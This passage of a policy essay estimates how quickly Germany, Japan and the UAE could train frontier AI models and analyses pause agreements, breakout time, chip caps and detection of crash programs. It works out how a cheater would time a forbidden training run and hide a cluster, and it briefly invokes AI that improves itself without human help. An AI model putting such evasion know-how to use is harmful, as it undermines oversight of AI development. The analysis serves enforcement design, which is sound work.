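Because of this decline, a program with few chips can finish sooner by starting its training run later. Each month of delay shortens the run by about 8 percent, so if the run would last longer than a year, a month's delay saves more than a month. The timetables limit runs to nine months, the longest that Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumed.

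### The timetables

The table gives the number of months from the crisis to a finished model. The estimates for the second and third targets cover only models that the state trains itself and assume that new open-weight releases stop on the first day. In the last column, an agreement freezes both the frontier and research on better methods, but the state can still buy chips.

| State and target | Chips on sale, frontier moving | Chips denied, frontier moving | Frontier frozen |
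|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: fallback | 1–6 | 1–6 | 1–6 |
| Germany: starting frontier | 14–33 | 14–33 | 17–43 |
| Germany: parity | Not reached | Not reached | 17–43 |
| Japan: fallback | 1–6 | 1–6 | 1–6 |
| Japan: starting frontier | 19–40 | 20–42 | 20–43 |
| Japan: parity | Not reached | Not reached | 20–43 |
| UAE: fallback | 1–6 | 1–6 | 1–6 |
| UAE: starting frontier | 16–39 | 19–41 | 17–42 |
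| UAE: parity | Not reached | Not reached | 17–42 |

The fallback takes about the same time in all three states because each already has enough chips to run a downloaded model. Adapting the model, connecting it to the software that ministries and hospitals use, and testing it would take one to six months.

A chip embargo does surprisingly little to delay a model at the level of the starting frontier. In the slow German case, the government takes six months to decide and another 12 to assemble a team, so training starts in month 18. By then, better methods have cut the compute required from 5 × 10²⁶ to 1.07 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which JUPITER can perform in about five months. New chips might not arrive until month 30, after this training run has ended. Post-training and repairs take another ten months, bringing the total to 33 months.

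Japan and the UAE have smaller clusters, so in the slow case they would wait almost two years for better methods and then train for nine months. Imported chips would save them at most three months. Saudi Arabia, whose largest running cluster has about a third as much computing power, would need 30–55 months without imports.

These results support Woodward and Rogoyski's claim about last year's model, though in the slow cases the model would be three years old. They also roughly fit the record of corporate newcomers, although those companies had better access to chips and leading models.

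The low ends of the ranges are unlikely, because they require a quick decision, fast recruiting and a nearly flawless training run. A program could also take longer than the high ends, and one that chose bad leaders could fail altogether, like many nuclear programs.

### Why parity is out of reach while the frontier moves

Chips matter far more for parity. If OpenAI's stock of 1.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2026 triples every year, it will reach 46 million by January 2029. A state with 300,000 Blackwell chips would have the equivalent of 750,000, or one sixty-first as much. If that ratio then stayed constant, the state would remain

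ln 61 / ln (2.8 × 3) = 1.9 years

behind. If stocks only doubled each year, the lag would be 20 months. Leicht's 3 million chips would reduce it to between 4 and 10 months, which is close to the frontier but still not parity.

Chinese open-weight developers also have far fewer chips than the American leaders, but they stay closer to the frontier than this formula predicts. Distillation probably explains much of the difference, so a state that could still buy access to the leading models might also do better than predicted.

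If the state is denied chips, it falls further behind each year. Better methods still increase its effective computing power by a factor of 2.8 a year, but the leaders' grows by a factor of 8.4. The program therefore makes about as much progress in a year as the leaders make in six months. A program that was 20 months behind when it finished its first model would be 32 months behind two years later.

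A state could still reach parity briefly, for instance if a leading developer paused training for safety reasons or the program found a better method first. Leicht thinks a frontier model "helps for about three months", after which the program has to produce the next one.

### If an agreement freezes the frontier and then collapses

A freeze brings parity within reach, but it also stops the compute requirement from falling, and that decline would have been the program's main outside help. Imported chips therefore matter more under a freeze. In the slow case, JUPITER would need 23 months for a run that 75,000 Blackwell chips could finish in three.

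A state that began its program on the first day of the freeze would reach parity after 17 to 43 months, if the agreement lasted that long and allowed followers to catch up. If the agreement collapsed earlier, the gap would depend on how much work was left. For example, a program that needed 30 months would end up about 14 points, or a year, behind if the agreement collapsed after 18.

The leaders could also jump ahead after the collapse if they had kept buying chips. If their stock tripled each year during a two-year freeze, they would restart with nine times as much computing power. At recent rates, that would add about 11 points in the first new training run, not counting any improvement in methods.

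A state that started its crash program only when the agreement collapsed would gain nothing from the freeze unless it had used the time to build up chips and staff. Otherwise, the frontier would be advancing as it tried to catch up, and it would need as long as a state that had never signed an agreement.

### What would change the estimates most

Continued open releases would save more time than anything the states could do themselves. Within four to seven months of starting a crash program, they could download a model as capable as the best ones available when the program began.

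The next table shows the largest other changes for the starting frontier, assuming that releases stop. Each calculation changes only one assumption.

| Case | Months | Change that saves most | Change that costs most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, chips denied | 14–33 | No failed starts or repairs: 14–27 | Leaders keep new methods secret: 15–41 |
| Japan, chips denied | 20–42 | Noetra's planned cluster already running: 15–32 | Leaders keep new methods secret: 23–64 |
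| UAE, chips denied | 19–41 | Seizing 75,000 chips at Stargate UAE: 13–27 | Leaders keep new methods secret: 21–63 |
| Germany, frontier frozen | 17–43 | Chips delivered before the crisis: 17–34 | Chips denied as well: 17–51 |
| Japan, frontier frozen | 20–43 | Noetra's planned cluster already running: 16–36 | Chips denied as well: 28–94 |
| UAE, frontier frozen | 17–42 | Seizing 75,000 chips at Stargate UAE: 14–29 | Chips denied as well: 25–86 |

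In the rows on secrecy, the methods available to the program improve by a factor of 1.7 a year instead of 2.8. This delays Germany by up to eight months, and Japan and the UAE by up to 22 months because they depend more on waiting for better methods. If they could import chips, the same degree of secrecy would delay them by about one month. The main benefit of being able to buy chips is therefore protection against delays if the leaders become more secretive.

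With chips on sale, Japan and the UAE can also reach the starting frontier in two ways, through imported chips or a domestic cluster. If the imported chips arrive late, the domestic cluster can reach it a few months later. A long war that delayed new Emirati data centers would add only about two months to the slow case. A freeze would cut off imports and leave only the domestic cluster, and Japan might then need almost eight years.

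Recruiting a complete team in advance would save Germany only three or four months, because the team would spend part of the time gained waiting for methods that JUPITER can run. Finishing the cluster it has already planned would save Japan up to ten months. The UAE would save even more time by seizing the chips at Stargate UAE, but it would lose further chip deliveries and perhaps American help with air defense.

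Emergency permit rules matter mainly under a freeze. If the German government kept its normal rules, power for the new chips would arrive only after about 50 months, and JUPITER would have to do the whole run. The delay would be as long as under a chip embargo.

### What would show the estimates wrong

The compute requirement is the least certain input. If matching the best models of December 2026 took 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the upper figure, Germany would need up to 57 months without imported chips, instead of 33, and about 42 months with them. An embargo would then delay Germany much more, and the first two columns of the timetable would no longer be similar.

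New open-weight models will show whether followers still benefit from better methods. If they keep matching the scores of year-old models with about a third of the compute, the assumed rate is sound. If compute requirements fall more slowly as the leaders publish less and block distillation, the estimates for Japan and the UAE are much too short.

Peacetime programs can also test these estimates. If Noetra matches the frontier of December 2026 within 20 months, without emergency powers, the Japanese range is too pessimistic. If several well-funded teams with clusters like JUPITER still fall short after four years, all of the ranges are too optimistic. The estimated waiting times for chips would be wrong if Nvidia delivered 75,000 of them to a new buyer within six months.

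AI agents could make all of these figures obsolete. They assume that people do most of the research and that the leaders' pace stays near 14 points a year. Open-weight agents good enough to replace much of a team would shorten the time to the starting frontier, while better private agents would delay parity even further. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay on enforcing a pause, argues that progress is hard to predict because each model speeds up work on the next, and that a breakout time planned as three years might turn out to be one. If the estimates here were too long by the same factor of three, Germany would reach the starting frontier in 5 to 11 months.

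## Latent capability and agreements to slow AI

An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI would cover the developers of nearly all frontier models, but it would also give everyone else time to catch up. How long the two countries could hold back alone is therefore limited by how soon the fastest outsider could catch up. Under a freeze, a German crash program that could still buy chips would reach the frontier in 17 to 43 months. If it then advanced at half the leaders' former pace, it would be 7 points above the frozen frontier on Epoch's index within another year. By then the US and Chinese governments would have had to bring Germany into the agreement, stop its program or resume their own.

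They could gain time by refusing to sell chips, which could lengthen the slowest Japanese case to almost eight years. But an embargo would give outsiders a good reason to stay out of the agreement.

A third state can also undermine a freeze without reaching the frontier. If its laboratories publish better training methods, anyone who wants to cheat needs fewer chips.

### A pause defined by breakout time

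A pause must specify what developers may not do. Governments could freeze each company at its current level, let companies that are behind catch up with the leader, ban models above some dangerous level, or cap chips and training compute. A September 2026 proposal, published shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, takes its approach from the Iran nuclear deal. Governments would set the limits so that a skilled, well-funded team that broke them would still need two to three years to build a dangerous model.

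A dangerous model here means one that can improve AI without human help or could help someone release a new and deadly virus. The proposal's author thinks that in September AI was one to two years from full self-improvement, so a freeze at the frontier would leave too little time. Governments could lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips or lowering the permitted capability. The author proposes destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

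The target is so long because models help to build their successors, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous model should take less time than the fifth before it. The author wants to be confident that the true breakout time is at least a year, since governments react slowly and the leaders of many organizations meet only once a year. The author could tolerate a three-year plan that turned out to give one year, but not a one-year plan that turned out to give four months. The author admits the exact figure is arbitrary.

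The limits would also change over time. If someone leaked a method that made training 20 percent more efficient, the authority in charge could order developers to destroy the best permitted model and go back to the previous one. The authority could also lower the cap on chips if someone released an open-weight model above the permitted level.

### What destroying models would achieve

Governments can't push anyone's starting point below the best open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. The proposal puts open models six to eight months behind the frontier. If the dangerous level is one to two years beyond the frontier, it is 18 to 32 months beyond those open models at the leaders' pace. By December, the best open model was only about three months behind on published scores, which shortens the range to 15–27 months. Destroying every closed model would therefore meet the two-year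 minimum only if the dangerous level is near the far end of the author's one-to-two-year estimate.

Building on the best permitted model would also save a cheater little compute. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train and the best permitted model took 5 × 10²⁶. Even if none of the earlier work were wasted, the cheater would save only a tenth of the training compute. Halving the cheater's chips would have a larger effect, because it would double the time the training run takes.

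The author suggests that a pause permitting GPT-6 might be about as safe as one permitting the older Fable 5 with twice as many chips. This makes sense only if GPT-6 speeds up research a great deal. The two pauses would be about equally safe if the work left from Fable 5 to the dangerous level were twice the work left from GPT-6. Because the models came out only about three months apart, a steady pace would put the dangerous level about three months beyond GPT-6, but the author estimates one to two years.

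So the case for destroying models depends mainly on how useful they are for doing research. There is little evidence on that, and AI agents also need chips, so a cap on chips would limit how many agents a cheater could run. A cap would also be easier for inspectors to verify than the destruction of models, because nobody can prove that every copy of a model's weights is gone.

### How many chips a pause could allow

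A Blackwell chip at 35 percent utilization performs 7.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. A training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use about ten times the upper estimate of the compute needed to match the frontier of December 2026. It would take about 660 days on 100,000 chips and about 18 years on 10,000. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a cheater who waits before starting would need much less time to train an equally capable model.

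| Start of the run | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 660 days | 18 years |
| After one year | 220 days | 6 years |
| After two years | 73 days | 2 years |
| After three years | 24 days | 8 months |

If the run would take *R* years with today's methods and the cheater waits *t* years before starting, the total time is

t + R / 3^t.

The total time, including waiting and training, is shortest if the cheater starts when the training run would take about 11 months. With 100,000 chips, it would wait seven or eight months and finish after 18 months, instead of the 22 it would need if it started immediately. With 10,000 chips, it would wait 33 months and finish after 44 months instead of 18 years. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer is equivalent to about 9,500 Blackwell chips, close to the smaller case.

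Reducing the cap from 100,000 chips to 10,000 adds 16 years to the breakout time if research on better methods stops, but only about two years if it continues. The proposal would ban such research and assumes that the ban would stop most of it. That assumption seems optimistic, because a small team can test many ideas on a few hundred chips.

The same calculation gives the largest cap that meets the proposal's target.

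| Breakout time | Research on methods stopped | Efficiency triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 90,000 chips | 60,000 chips |
| 3 years | 60,000 chips | 20,000 chips |

If research continued, the cap would also have to fall by two thirds every year to keep the breakout time the same. A cap of 20,000 chips would fall to about 2,200 after two years, roughly half the number in SoftBank's largest cluster today.

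These caps don't account for the time that post-training and failed runs would take, which would give the enforcers another four to ten months. But the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model is a guess. If 10²⁷ FLOP were enough, every cap in the table would have to be a fifth as high.

The proposal would cap the chips that any one entity holds, but to restrain a government, the cap would have to apply to the whole country. Otherwise, a state with ten companies that each held the maximum of 60,000 chips could combine them and finish the run in 110 days, if it could connect the sites well enough.

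The leading companies would have to give up the most. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 680,000 Blackwell chips in January 2026, so a cap of 60,000 would leave it with less than a tenth. If governments exempted chips that serve customers, as they might want to, OpenAI could switch those chips to training and finish the forbidden run in a little over three months, so the agreement would have almost no breakout time.

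### Reassurance and suspicion

States may find it easier to stop developing AI if they keep the means to start again. A government can more readily accept the risk that others will cheat on an agreement if it is able to resume its own work. That ability also makes cheating less attractive, since a cheater's lead would last only until the others caught up. Ward-Jackson and McBride claim that AI latency would give Europe deterrence as well as resilience, but they don't discuss in their proposal how rivals would react.

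*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes a similar debate about nuclear weapons. In 1984, the disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. No warhead could then go off by accident, and a government planning an attack would still expect nuclear retaliation once its victim had rearmed. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz thought this arrangement would be unstable, because every state would hurry to rearm before its rivals could exploit a head start. Thomas Schelling had warned in 1962 that a state might start a war to keep its opponent from rearming first.

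Waltz's objection is stronger for AI. A state that rebuilt its bombs a few months after its rival would still deter an attack, but a state that resumed AI development a few months late might never catch up, especially if the leader was using its models to speed up research. During a pause, each side would therefore monitor the other's idle chips and consider restarting first.

### The nuclear evidence

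*Influence Without Arms* (2024), by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, provides the most systematic evidence on whether nuclear latency deters or provokes. Fuhrmann and his collaborators identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. Using data from 1946 to 2010, he then measured how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations before and after one of them acquired such a plant. To separate the plant's effect from general trends, he statistically compared these changes with those in similar pairs.

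The effect depended on whether the latent state seemed to be racing to build a bomb. The rivals' foreign policies became 8–12 percent more similar for at least six years if it wasn't, and 10–32 percent less similar if it was. States that didn't race also had fewer international crises, while racing led to arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack. In earlier work, Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases from 1942 to 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking a rival's nuclear plants.

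Fuhrmann's statistics are limited because he could code only what the latent states did. Deterrence depends on what their rivals believed, and officials in the same government often believe different things. He therefore considers the statistics secondary to his case studies. UN votes are also an indirect measure of security. If two rivals were already becoming friendlier, that could explain both the restraint and the more similar votes.

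Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark reached a less favorable conclusion. They compared data on latency with military and bargaining outcomes and found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence", according to the abstract published by the Rising Powers Initiative. Fuhrmann objects that earlier studies looked for a single yes-or-no answer, which could hide opposite effects in restrained and racing states.

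In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) examined when nuclear latency helps a state win concessions from the United States. Japan, for example, used the threat of an unrestricted civilian nuclear program when it wanted Okinawa back. Volpe found that South Korea, Japan and North Korea had the most leverage around the point where they could produce material for a bomb. A state with less capacity couldn't credibly threaten to build one, while a state with more struggled to convince American officials that it would stop in return for a concession. His 2023 book reaches the same conclusion from the cases of Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, according to the summary in New Books Network's *Leveraging Latency*.

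### Whether the evidence applies to AI

Fuhrmann's finding about restraint probably applies to AI. Other governments should worry less about a state that adapts open models in public than about one that trains large models in secret. But restraint is harder to demonstrate in AI. A nuclear state can avoid work that is useful only for weapons, such as preparing a test site. A developer would follow almost the same steps to train a forbidden model as a permitted one, and only the size of the run would differ.

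Volpe's middle range would also be brief for a state running a crash AI program. The seven countries that succeeded in developing centrifuges needed ten years on average to get their first demonstration plant running, which left plenty of time for bargaining. A crash AI program could go from adapting downloaded models to training its own frontier models in two or three years. During that time, the state might be able to trade restraint for chips or guaranteed access to American models. Afterwards, other governments might not trust it to stop.

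Latent states also can't retaliate quickly. Fuhrmann thinks nuclear latency can deter a fast invasion only if a state is within days of a bomb. A country that needs at least 17 months to reach a frozen frontier can hardly deter an American or Chinese developer from cheating. The United States and China could deter each other, because their chips are already running and could return to training within days.

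Preventive attacks may be more tempting against AI programs than against nuclear ones. States hesitate to bomb operating nuclear plants partly because doing so could spread radiation, and some plants are deep underground. Data centers are large buildings on the surface and contain nothing radioactive. A government might therefore see sabotage as an easy way to enforce a pause, even against a state that only wanted a fallback.

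On balance, the nuclear evidence favors latency that other states can inspect, and gives much less support to the idea that a country can make itself safer by building up its capacity in secret.

### Detecting a crash program

How long a breakout time needs to be depends on how soon the other states would notice a violation:

time left to stop it = breakout time − time to detect − time to agree on a response.

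If breakout takes 24 months, detecting the program takes nine, and agreeing on a response takes six, nine months remain to carry out the response. If the true breakout time were only 12 months, the program would finish three months before the response began. This possibility is the best argument for the proposal's wide margin.

Some parts of a crash program are much easier to detect than others. The table gives rough estimates for a state without a frontier developer.

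| Part of the program | What other states could notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and funding | Emergency laws and budget debates | At once in Germany and Japan, possibly never in the Gulf |
| Recruiting | Well-known researchers leaving their employers | Within 3–6 months |
| Large chip order | Orders at Nvidia and its suppliers | Usually 9 months or more before delivery |
| New data center | Construction, cooling units and power lines in satellite images | 4–16 months before the first chips run |
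| Taking over an existing cluster | Complaints from users who lose access | Within days or weeks |
| Adapting or distilling models | Unusual numbers of queries to closed models | Often never |
| Research on better methods | Hardly anything | Often only when the new model appears |

A large program that imports its chips would be hard to hide. Nvidia would know about the order immediately, and the US government would probably learn of it soon afterwards. The data center would also be conspicuous, because 100,000 Blackwell chips draw 250–290 megawatts with cooling, about as much as a small aluminum smelter.

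A cluster of 10,000 chips is much easier to hide. It draws 25–29 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary data center, and fits into roughly 140 racks. A government could move the racks. Libya moved its centrifuges in 2002 because it feared an attack, and an Iraqi scientist buried centrifuge parts under a rose bush in his garden. Chips that report their location would be harder to hide, if their owners couldn't disable the feature. Without such chips, a tight cap would need frequent inspections, because a cheater could exceed it with a cluster that satellites might miss.

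A program that uses chips already in the country would give even less physical warning. If Germany used JUPITER to train a model at the level of the starting frontier, the building would look the same from outside, but researchers across Europe would lose their computing time and ask why. In the UAE, the American companies that operate the largest clusters would notice a takeover at once. A state that owned its chips and employed only its own citizens could keep the program secret much longer.

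Detecting a cluster also doesn't reveal what it is for. Japan's Noetra plans to install 27,500 Rubin chips, equivalent to about 44,000 Blackwell chips, for models that Japanese companies can use. Another government could mistake that for the start of a crash program, or a future Japanese government could use it as cover for one. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to see which runs the cluster carries out and how long they take. Inspectors can measure the uranium at nuclear plants, but nobody has yet set up an equivalent system for AI.

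Even good intelligence may leave doubts. In early 1991, Norman Schwarzkopf, the commander of the coalition against Iraq, feared that Saddam Hussein might already have a nuclear device, but Iraq had only an unfinished crash program. A government that misjudged an AI program in the same way might attack a project that posed no threat, or resume its own development unnecessarily.

### What third states could accept

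The safest way to prevent a crash program is to remove the reason for it, which the leading states could do by promising every signatory lasting access to the best permitted models. If they offered that access only over the internet, they could switch it off, as the US government did in June 2026, so the promise would give signatories little assurance.

They could instead give signatories the weights to run in their own data centers. This would provide a dependable fallback, but each recipient would start a breakout from the frozen frontier rather than 5 to 8 points below it. At the leaders' former pace, gaining those points would take four to seven months, so breakout time would shrink by that much. A pause with a three-year margin could tolerate that loss, but one with a one-year margin would lose a third to more than half of its warning time.
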